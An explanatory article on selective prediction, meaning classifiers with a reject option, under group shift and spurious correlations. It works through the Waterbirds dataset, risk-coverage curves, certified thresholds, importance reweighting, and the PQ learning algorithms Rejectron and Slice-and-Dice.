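# Selective prediction under group shift and spurious correlations

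## Abstaining classifiers, groups and the Waterbirds test

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or comments into fixed classes, labels every input. A selective classifier gives a label only when its confidence on that input meets a threshold. This approach is also called classification with a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

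Abstaining usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but the size of the reduction depends on the data. A threshold that lets few errors through on one set of images may let many through on another that has more images on which the model is confidently wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly on datasets with a misleading cue, especially Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with swapped backgrounds.

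### Abstention as a safety mechanism

Abstaining can prevent serious harm, since a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient while an abstention only sends the case back to a doctor. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies a chest X-ray as free of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), with a confidence of 0.7. If the threshold is 0.8, the model abstains and the doctor looks at the X-ray instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the example of a self-driving car that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that can't abstain makes a prediction even when it is likely to be inaccurate, which is a bad property in a tool that supports serious decisions.

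This arrangement works only if doctors have time to review the cases the model abstains on and the model's confidence is low where it is wrong. The second condition is much harder to meet.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve that joins them

Geifman and El-Yaniv write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). For an input x, f(x) is the predicted label, and g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. In most of the work on the subject g comes from a confidence score κ(x) and a threshold τ: the system answers when κ(x) ≥ τ. Two quantities then describe its performance. With y for the correct label and P for probability over the test data, they are

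coverage(τ) = P[κ(x) ≥ τ]

selective risk(τ) = P[f(x) ≠ y and κ(x) ≥ τ] / coverage(τ)

Coverage is the fraction of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. An abstention counts as neither right nor wrong, so a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering very few inputs. Each measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other.

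The table lists ten photographs, with invented confidences, from the most confident prediction to the least. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so the system answers that photograph and all those above it.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
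| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.83 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.76 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 0.68 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 0.61 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 0.54 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The rows trace a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. At full coverage, on the right-hand edge, the risk is 30%. As coverage falls to 70%, the risk zigzags down to 14% because the system stops answering two photographs it gets wrong and one it gets right. The risk then climbs to 25% at 40% coverage, because the system discards only correct answers and keeps a mistake it made with confidence 0.91. Once the threshold passes 0.91, the risk drops to zero. A perfect confidence score would have ranked all three mistakes last, and the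 curve would have reached zero at 70% coverage and stayed there. Many papers plot selective accuracy instead, which turns the curve upside down.

A user can fix either selective risk or coverage and optimize the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the two versions the bounded-improvement model and the bounded-abstention model. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a maximum selective risk and maximizes coverage. With a maximum of 15%, the system in the table answers seven photographs. In the bounded-abstention model, the user sets a minimum coverage and minimizes risk. With a minimum of 80%, the lowest risk in the table is 22%, at 90% coverage. If the limit on risk must come with a statistical guarantee, the result is a certified threshold.

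### Chow's rule

There is a simple answer to the question of where the threshold ought to be, provided that one can put a price on abstaining. Let a mistake cost 1, an abstention cost c and a correct answer cost nothing. If the prediction has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore the cheaper option when 1 − p < c, or

p > 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. With c = 0.2, the system answers when its chance p of being right is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact value of p, only whether it exceeds 0.8. In a two-class problem, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the rule never abstains if c is above one half.

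Chow's rule is optimal for the true p, but a neural network only estimates p from its training data. The true p depends on the population as well as the image. For example, the chance that a half-hidden bird in front of a forest is a landbird depends on how many waterbirds in that population are in front of forests. If the mix changes, an estimate that was correct for the old population can be badly wrong for the new one.

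### Where the confidence comes from

The most common confidence score is softmax response. The last layer of a classifying network usually turns its class scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and softmax response is the largest of these.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network several times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and measures how much the output for the predicted class varies. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used ten runs per input and treated low variation as high confidence.

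An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and its confidence is computed from statistics of their combined outputs, such as how much they agree. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv considered this too resource-intensive for deep networks and described Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble-like substitute that needs only one trained network.

These scores don't have to be accurate probabilities to be useful, because the risk-coverage curve depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Rescaling a score without changing that ranking doesn't change the curve. But scores that rank inputs differently can produce very different curves. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. On two smaller image collections,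 the two scores gave nearly identical curves.

### How Waterbirds is built

All the quantities so far are averages over a test set, and an average can hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly. Such groups often arise from a spurious correlation, where a cue is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to study one such cue, the background of a photograph, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

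The Waterbirds dataset combines birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection with backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene images. Caltech-UCSD Birds includes each bird's species and a pixel-level mask of its outline, which was used to cut the bird out of its photograph and paste it onto a new background. Seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, puffins and others) and waterfowl (mallards, mergansers and others) are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". Water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

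The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training examples, of which the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) list the same sizes for all the groups in the three splits. The percentages are shares of each split.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 (38.9%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
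| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 (38.9%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 (11.1%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 (11.1%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

### Why this is a test of group shift

Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups and allow the test data to be any other mixture of the same groups. In this kind of change, called group shift, the proportions of the groups change but the contents of each group stay the same. Waterbirds is close to a pure case because the same procedure produced every image. Its training and test sets differ in how often bird and background go together, but hardly in the share of waterbirds, which is 23% in training and 22% in test.

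A classifier that looked only at the background would label every bird on land a landbird and every bird on water a waterbird. It would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but on only 2,897 of the 5,794 test images (exactly half).

Abstention does not fix a classifier that uses only the background. Suppose such a classifier follows Chow's rule with c = 0.1, so it answers only when its confidence is above 0.9. In the training data, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds, but only 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. The classifier therefore answers on land, abstains on water, and has a selective risk of 1.6%. On the test data, the same rule gives a selective risk of 22%, because 642 of the 2,897 birds on land are waterbirds and the classifier labels them all landbirds with 98.4% confidence. Real networks also use features of the bird, so they do better, but the background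 still influences them strongly. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to minimize the average loss, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

The 97.3% describes performance without the shift, because it is an average that weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use this weighting because the test set is much more balanced than the training set, and Jones and colleagues use it for both accuracy and coverage. The background-only classifier would score 95% by the same method, although it gets half of the test images wrong. The effect of the shift is visible in the results for each group, or in an unweighted average over the test images.

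The validation set can also mislead anyone studying thresholds, because it has practically the same group mix as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues chose this deliberately, to compare training methods with stable settings, and they stress that in a typical application the validation data would be a random portion of the skewed training data. A threshold set on the official validation split therefore faces almost no group shift at test time, even if the model was trained on a different mix. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, calibrate this way on the 1,199 validation images and test on the 5,794 test images. Their models are frozen and were never trained on Waterbirds, so their "minority groups" are groups that are rare in a training set the models never used. An experiment on whether a threshold still works under group shift has to make the group proportions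 differ between calibration and test, by resampling or reweighting one of the two.

### Measuring abstention group by group

Group coverage and group selective risk are coverage and selective risk calculated within a single group. The classifier receives only the image, not its group, and applies the same threshold to every image. Suppose the three photographs with confidences 0.91, 0.68 and 0.61 in the ten-photograph table are waterbirds on land. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier answers for 70% of all the photographs but only one of these three, a coverage gap of 37 percentage points, and that one answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can widen existing accuracy differences between groups in this way while average accuracy improves.

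Measuring performance on each group takes many images, so the test set splits each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds. If it kept the training proportions, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642. Even 642 can be too few if a model abstains on most of them, and Sahoo and colleagues report no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered images.

### Four other datasets with a misleading cue

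Jones and colleagues used Waterbirds alongside four other datasets, and later work often draws on the same collection.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the hair is blond. The misleading attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. CivilComments contains comments on online articles, labeled toxic or non-toxic. The misleading attribute is the mention of a Christian identity, which is correlated with the non-toxic label. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading attribute is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is correlated with contradiction. CheXpert-device contains chest X-rays, labeled by whether they show pleural effusion. The misleading attribute is a support device, which is correlated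 with effusion because doctors treat effusions with chest drains.

In the last of these, the patients who matter most to a doctor are those with fluid around the lung and no device. The cue is misleading for them, and they may not have been diagnosed yet. The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation word, but standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

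The datasets also differ in how much shift they contain. Jones and colleagues removed examples from the CheXpert training set until label and device matched in 90% of those left, so its training data are more skewed than its test data, as in Waterbirds. CelebA's official splits have nearly the same proportions. By the counts in *Mind the GAP*, blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and test images, and the test set has 180 of them. Results on CelebA show what happens within a rare group, but readers have to infer what would happen if that group became common.

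### Other kinds of shift

Group shift covers only some of the changes a model can face in use. Blur, noise or bad lighting changes the images within every group, even if the group proportions stay fixed. Inputs can also come from a new class. If someone shows a bat to a bird classifier, neither label is correct and the only good response is to abstain. A new site, such as another hospital, tends to bring several changes at once, including different equipment and patients.

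*Classification with Reject Option* draws an older distinction between ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the label is uncertain, and novelty rejection, for inputs in a region with little or no training data. The bat calls for novelty rejection. A blurred photograph may call for either, depending on whether the blur hides the bird or makes the picture unlike anything in the training set. A waterbird on land does not fit either description well, because its label is clear to a person and the training set contains 56 pictures like it, with familiar forests and birds. The danger is that the network misclassifies such an ordinary-looking image with high confidence.

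In practice, the kinds of shift overlap. If a model for detecting pleural effusion does worse at a new hospital, the cause may be the scanner, or it may be that the hospital sees more patients who have no drain yet. You can't tell which from the overall error rate.

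## What can be proved about error when the test data differ

The standard theorem behind a certified threshold only covers test data from the same population as the calibration data. When the proportions of the groups change, the error rate among answers can rise far above the certified level, by an amount that depends on the coverage and risk within each group. Stronger guarantees require additional information, such as group labels for the calibration data, the new proportions, or a batch of unlabeled test inputs.

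### Certifying a threshold on one population

Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained classifier, a confidence score and m labeled calibration examples. The user picks a target r for the selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Their algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk, looks for the lowest threshold it can certify:

1. Sort the calibration examples by confidence.
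2. Put the threshold at the confidence of the middle example. Count the n examples at or above it and the e errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below r, move the threshold halfway down the remaining list, so that the system answers more. Otherwise move it halfway up.
5. Repeat this k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, then return the last threshold and its bound.

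The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing e errors or fewer in n answers would be

Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to e.

The algorithm solves for the b that makes this chance equal to δ/k. If the true risk were higher than b, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than δ/k. With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ. For 5,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13, and the system needs 943 answers without a mistake to certify a risk of at most 1%.

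Dividing δ by k accounts for the search, because each of the k bounds then fails with probability at most δ/k, and the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The published proof sketch treats every threshold as if it were fixed beforehand, although the later ones are chosen using the labels. A stricter approach fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and divides δ by the length of the list. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) does this, using separate data to draw up the list and to test it. This approach needs modestly more data. With 1,000 candidates, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 1,375 answers with no errors, instead of 943.

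Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error stayed below the reported bound at all six targets. But the reported bounds are tighter than the formula allows. At the 1% target, the system made about 31 errors in 3,911 calibration answers. The formula then gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper's table lists 0.99%. The theorem doesn't depend on the table, but a real 99.9% guarantee of 1% error would probably leave less coverage than 78%.

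The theorem makes no assumption about the network or the confidence score. If the score ranks mistakes badly, the algorithm may return a bound well above the target, so users have to check the bound. The theorem also holds for any population, so such guarantees are called "distribution-free". But the calibration examples must be independent draws from that population, and the guarantee on b covers only the selective risk on that same population.

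### Errors among answers and errors among all inputs

Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, also chooses a threshold on calibration data, but Yu and Liu point out that it bounds an expected loss over all inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention, its expected value is the fraction of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, which equals coverage times selective risk. A 2% limit on this expected loss allows a selective risk of 2% at full coverage, but if the system answers only one input in ten, it allows 20% of the answers a doctor reads to be wrong.

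Selective risk is harder to bound because it is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary from sample to sample. Yu and Liu avoid this problem by rewriting the ratio as an average. Let A be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let L be the loss. The selective risk is at most r exactly when the average of A(L − r) is at most zero. A correct answer contributes −r to this average, a wrong answer contributes 1 − r, and an abstention contributes nothing. Their certificate bounds selective risk and coverage together, which rules out a system that meets its risk target by hardly ever answering. It too assumes that calibration and test data come from one population. Yu and Liu claim no robustness to shift, and they use ImageNet-V2, a second test set for the ImageNet classes, only as a descriptive stress test.

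### Selective risk as a weighted average over groups

Suppose now that the model and the threshold stay fixed while the proportions of the groups change. Let q_g be the share of group g in the test population, C_g the coverage within the group and R_g the selective risk within it. A random test input belongs to group g and gets an answer with probability q_g C_g. It belongs to group g and gets a wrong answer with probability q_g C_g R_g. Adding up over the groups and dividing gives

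selective risk(q) = Σ q_g C_g R_g / Σ q_g C_g.

Take two groups. In group A the system answers 90% of the inputs and gets 1% of its answers wrong. In group B it answers 50% and gets 40% of those wrong. If the calibration population is 95% group A and 5% group B, the selective risk is

(0.95 × 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.01855 / 0.88 = 2.1%.

In a population with equal shares, it is 0.1045 / 0.70 = 14.9%, although the system behaves the same on every input.

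| Share of group B | Coverage | Wrong answers among all inputs | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 88% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 86% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 80% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

When group B makes up 5% of the inputs, it accounts for fewer than 3% of the answers but more than half of the errors, so a small change in its share has a large effect on selective risk. With enough calibration data from the 95/5 population, one could certify this threshold at a selective risk of 2.5%. By the formula, the risk exceeds that limit once group B makes up 6.7% of the test inputs.

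Abstention helps a little here. If the system also answered 90% of group B, with the same 40% error rate, the risk at equal shares would be 20.5% instead of 14.9%. An operator also gets some warning, because overall coverage falls from 88% to 70%, which is visible without labels. But if the system answered both groups equally often, there would be no such warning, because coverage would stay the same while the error rate rose.

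The background-only classifier on Waterbirds is an extreme case of this. It makes predictions only for birds shown against land, with a risk of 0 for landbirds and 1 for waterbirds, so the formula reduces to the share of waterbirds among those birds.

All of this takes C_g and R_g as given at one threshold. How they change as the threshold rises depends on the distribution of confidences within each group, which the signed-margin analysis in the next section covers.

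### A bound that survives any change of proportions

The formula is a weighted average of the group risks, with nonnegative weights q_g C_g. A bound r on the selective risk therefore holds for every mix of groups exactly when it holds in each group that the system sometimes answers. If R_g ≤ r in each of these groups, then Σ q_g C_g R_g ≤ r Σ q_g C_g, so the selective risk is at most r for any proportions. Conversely, if one of these groups has a risk above r, a population made up only of that group has a selective risk above r.

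The argument assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same, so that C_g and R_g carry over from calibration to test. If the waterbirds on land in the new data are mostly ducks in fog, the calibration values for that group no longer apply. The argument also limits only the risk, so in the two-group example coverage can still drop to 50% if group B dominates the test data.

The practical obstacle is a shortage of data. Suppose someone wants to bound the risk for all four Waterbirds groups at once with 95% confidence, at a single threshold fixed in advance. Splitting the 5% evenly gives each group a failure probability of 1.25%. The official validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. Even if the system answered all 133 correctly, the binomial upper bound on that group's risk would be 3.2%. A random validation sample of 1,199 images with the training proportions would contain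 only about 14 waterbirds on land, and the bound would be 27% even if the system answered all of them correctly. Setting a separate threshold for each group has the same problem.

Sometimes a practitioner knows a range for the group proportions. With two groups, the selective risk either only rises or only falls as group B's share grows, so the worst case is at one end of the range. In the example, if group B's share is at most 20%, the selective risk is at most 5.8%.

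### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new group proportions are known exactly, importance weighting can estimate the new selective risk from the old calibration data. It gives each calibration example the weight w_g = (new share of its group) / (old share of its group). The estimate is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers. When the proportions change from 95/5 to 50/50, an example from group A gets the weight 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53 and an example from group B gets 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. With accurate group figures, the estimate is 14.9%, which is the correct selective risk for the 50/50 mix.

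The price is noise. A common measure of it is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. As a fraction of the original sample it is

1 / (0.50² / 0.95 + 0.50² / 0.05) = 0.19.

A calibration set of 1,000 examples is therefore equivalent to about 190. The actual loss of precision in this example is greater, because the measure depends only on the weights, not on where the errors fall. Only 50 of the examples belong to group B, and the system answers about 25 of those, so the weighted estimate of 14.9% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 fresh examples from the 50/50 population.

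Weighting also invalidates the binomial bound, because a weighted sum of errors is not a count. One way to restore the bound is to discard examples until the calibration set has the new proportions. Keeping all 50 examples from group B and a random 50 from group A leaves 100 examples, a tenth of the original data, and the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv applies to them unchanged. Weighted versions of conformal risk control exist, but Yu and Liu note that they apply to a loss over all inputs, not to selective risk.

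Both methods need the group of every calibration example, and neither works for a group missing from the calibration data, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. They also need the group proportions in the new data, which a hospital that has just installed a system may not know. But the hospital will usually have many new X-rays without diagnoses, and a separate line of theory uses these.

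### PQ learning

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not use groups. Training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q, which need not be related to P. An adversary may choose the test inputs. The learning algorithm receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier f and a set S of inputs on which f answers.

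Something still has to connect training and test, and here it is the labeling rule. The correct label y(x) depends only on the input, follows the same rule in both populations, and belongs to a known class of rules. The difficulty of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Two rates then describe the result:

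rejection on P = Pr[x ∉ S], for x from P

error on Q = Pr[f(x) ≠ y(x) and x ∈ S], for x from Q

An algorithm PQ-learns the class if, for every P, every Q and every labeling rule in the class, the sum of these two rates is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The error here is a fraction of all test inputs, as in conformal risk control. Dividing it by the coverage on Q gives the selective risk. If ε is 2% and the system answers 10% of the test inputs, up to 20% of its answers may be wrong.

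The definition limits rejections on the training population P, even though the user cares about the test population Q, because no algorithm can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q. If Q consists entirely of inputs unlike anything in training, the system should reject them all. Goldwasser and colleagues derive two limits on rejections under Q. First, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Second, among test inputs that are at most Λ times as common in Q as in P, the rejected ones make up a share of all test inputs no larger than Λ times the rejection rate on P.

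The unlabeled test inputs are necessary. Almost any classifier makes some mistake with high confidence, and an adversary who finds one can send the same input repeatedly. A rule that uses each input alone will answer it every time. The attack can be detected only from the large number of near-identical inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters, using a misclassified image of each letter and 3,000 copies with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, a network trained together with its own reject option, had an error rate of only 0.81% when the test set contained unfamiliar capital letters, but it failed on the copied mistakes.

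### How Rejectron decides what to reject

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, looks for other rules that explain the training data equally well and then abstains where those rules disagree:

1. Train a classifier f that fits the labeled training data. Begin with S containing every input.
2. Search the class for a rule c that disagrees with f on as many of the test inputs in S as possible. Charge a penalty for each disagreement on a training input, large enough that a single one disqualifies c.
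3. If the best c disagrees with f on no more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise remove from S every input on which c and f disagree, and go back to step 2.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The error bound holds because the true labeling rule belongs to the class and fits the training data. If f were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs in the final S, the true rule would have qualified as c in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so if the class has limited VC dimension, the algorithm also rarely rejects new inputs from P.

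A class with only two rules, "label by the bird" and "label by the background", illustrates how Rejectron behaves on Waterbirds. If every training image had a matching background, both rules would fit perfectly, and step 1 might pick the background rule. The two rules disagree on about half of the test images, so Rejectron would reject those and label the rest correctly. The actual training set, however, has 240 mismatched images. The background rule gets all of them wrong, so step 1 picks the bird rule. Because no other rule in the class fits the training data, Rejectron rejects nothing and labels every test image correctly.

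A variant called URejectron ignores the labels and looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It therefore works with any separately trained classifier and with more than two classes, but it may reject inputs that Rejectron would keep. In the experiment with letters, Goldwasser and colleagues used its simplest form, a model trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected inputs that clearly looked like test data. This was enough to lower both the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q.

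### What the guarantee costs in data and computation

For Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 4,795, the size of the Waterbirds training set, this gives ε* = 0.40. The theorem then allows an error of 80%, which is too weak a bound to be useful. Reducing ε* to 1% takes about 14 million labeled examples, even for a class far simpler than any image network. Bounds of this type are usually pessimistic, but some loss of performance relative to ordinary learning is unavoidable. When the test data are like the training data, error is of order d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues show that under arbitrary shift, for some classes, no algorithm can push error plus rejection below the order of √(d/n). With d = 10 and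 a million examples, these rates are 0.001% and 0.3%, ignoring constants.

Label noise weakens the guarantees that are possible. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both populations, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate on the test population and the rejection rate on the training population are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is 3.5%.

Rejectron is also computationally demanding. To find the rule c in step 2, it builds an artificial dataset in which each test input has the opposite of f's label, then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on it. That requires a learning procedure that can handle arbitrarily wrong labels, and for many simple classes nobody knows a fast one. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker tool, reliable learning, is enough. A reliable learner must almost completely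 avoid one kind of error, such as false positives, and then find as many of the true positives as it can.

Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by the label that f predicts. Within each half it trains a reliable classifier to separate test inputs from training inputs, rejects the region that contains almost only test inputs, and repeats until little remains to reject. Reliability matters because a false alarm would reject inputs that belong to P. Dividing by predicted label can make the test inputs easier to separate. In an example from Kalai and Kanade, the training data are two opposite points on a circle, and the test data add another opposite pair. No straight line through the center separates the new pair from the old one, but after each pair is split by predicted label, a line can separate them.

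They also prove the converse, that any method for PQ learning yields a method for reliable learning, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors. This places PQ learning somewhere between ordinary learning and learning with arbitrary noise in difficulty. Conjunctions, which are rules of the form "all of these features are present", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but an efficient PQ learner for them would settle a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

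A different formulation avoids the √(d/n) floor. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed cost α for each abstention, as in Chow's rule, and add it to the cost of the errors. Their algorithm looks at every rule that fits the training data, works out the greatest loss that any of them could imply on the test inputs, and abstains so as to make this worst case as small as possible. The expected total cost is at most

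α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

If P and Q are the same, only the ordinary learning term remains. The shift adds at most the loss from abstaining on the part of Q that P doesn't cover, and the algorithm achieves this without knowing which part that is.

### Variants for tractable cases

These results hold for every possible P, and that generality causes much of the computational difficulty. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, but allows any test inputs. For rules that divide the input space with a flat boundary, earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of the number of dimensions, even on Gaussian inputs, but the paper's algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of dimensions for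 any fixed accuracy.

The method removes outliers from the test data. For a low-degree polynomial p, it compares the average of p(x)² on the test inputs with the average on the training distribution. If the test average is much larger, there must be a region where p(x)² is very large and almost none of the test points come from the training distribution. The algorithm rejects that region and repeats the process until no such polynomial has a much larger average on the remaining test inputs. Polynomial regression then works on those inputs.

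Goel and colleagues also study testable learning under distribution shift, a model that Klivans and colleagues had introduced shortly before. In this model, the algorithm accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its predictions must be accurate, and if there is no shift, it must accept. Earlier algorithms for this model could reject a test set that differed only minutely from the training data. Goel and colleagues give a tolerant version, which also accepts test sets whose total variation distance from the training distribution is of the same order as the permitted error ε.

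*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this work to sequences of decisions. It considers a program that learns to imitate an expert, such as a driver, and then acts in an environment that responds differently. The program is given the expert's actions in the training environment but only the resulting situations in the new one, as in dashcam footage. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the learned behavior with a small set of alternatives that fit the training demonstrations equally well, and stops at the first situation where one of them would act differently. Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would multiply the number of demonstrations needed by H². SeqRejectron removes that factor by evaluating whole sequences at once, provided the total loss over a sequence stays bounded.

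### Waterbirds and the assumptions of PQ learning

PQ learning assumes that the labeling rule doesn't change, and Waterbirds nearly satisfies this assumption. The species determines the label, so a gull pasted onto a forest background is still a waterbird. The assumption fails when the image doesn't determine the label, as when trees hide the bird. For such images, changing the group proportions also changes the labeling rule, and the theorems for noiseless labels don't cover this. Such cases are probably more common in text datasets where people disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

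The other main assumption, a class of rules with small VC dimension, describes modern image networks poorly, because a large network can often fit any labels it is given. If the class can label all the training and test images in every possible way, it contains a rule that agrees with f on the whole training set and disagrees with f on every test image. Rejectron then rejects the entire test set. The guarantee still holds, but Rejectron makes no errors only because it gives no answers. The theory helps only if the class is narrow enough for the 240 mismatched training images to rule out the background as an explanation, as they do in the two-rule example. Standard networks can fit those images by memorizing them, so the background can still influence their predictions on new birds.

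The misleading groups in Waterbirds are rare in training but not absent, and this affects which results apply. Landbirds on water are about 10.1 times as common in the test set as in the training set, and waterbirds on land about 9.5 times, so no kind of image is more than about 10.1 times as common in the test population. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit that applies here: a learner that rejects 1% of the training population rejects at most about 10% of the test population. The cruder limit adds the total variation distance between the two mixes of groups, which is 0.45, and so would allow 46%.

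Kalai and Kanade give a sharper version of their cost bound for the same situation. For any k ≥ 1, it replaces the total variation distance with the excess of Q over k times P, and multiplies the learning term by k. On Waterbirds, the excess is zero at k = 10.2, so the abstention term disappears. Only the learning term remains, and although it is about ten times as large, it shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. If groups are rare but present, the shift is therefore a shortage of data in this theory, and with enough examples a learner that searches a suitable class of rules does not need to abstain on them. For d = 10 and an abstention cost of 0.1, however, this version improves on the original only with about 70,000 or more labeled images, and Waterbirds has 4,795.

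None of these limits protects a particular group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training population, so a learner could reject 86% of them and still reject only 1% of the training population. A model with a 2% error rate over all test inputs can still be wrong on 18% of the waterbirds on land. The simplest form of URejectron would even tend to reject the mismatched birds. In a pool with equal numbers of training and test images, about 91% of the mismatched images come from the test set, so a model that could recognize them would classify them as test data. Rejecting them all removes only 5% of the training population but half of the test set.

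A testable learner would also be of little use here. Its tolerance is of order ε, and a total variation distance of 0.45 far exceeds that for any useful error rate, so it could reject the whole test set without violating its guarantee. The algorithms of Goel and colleagues also assume that training inputs follow a Gaussian or similarly simple distribution, and photographs do not.

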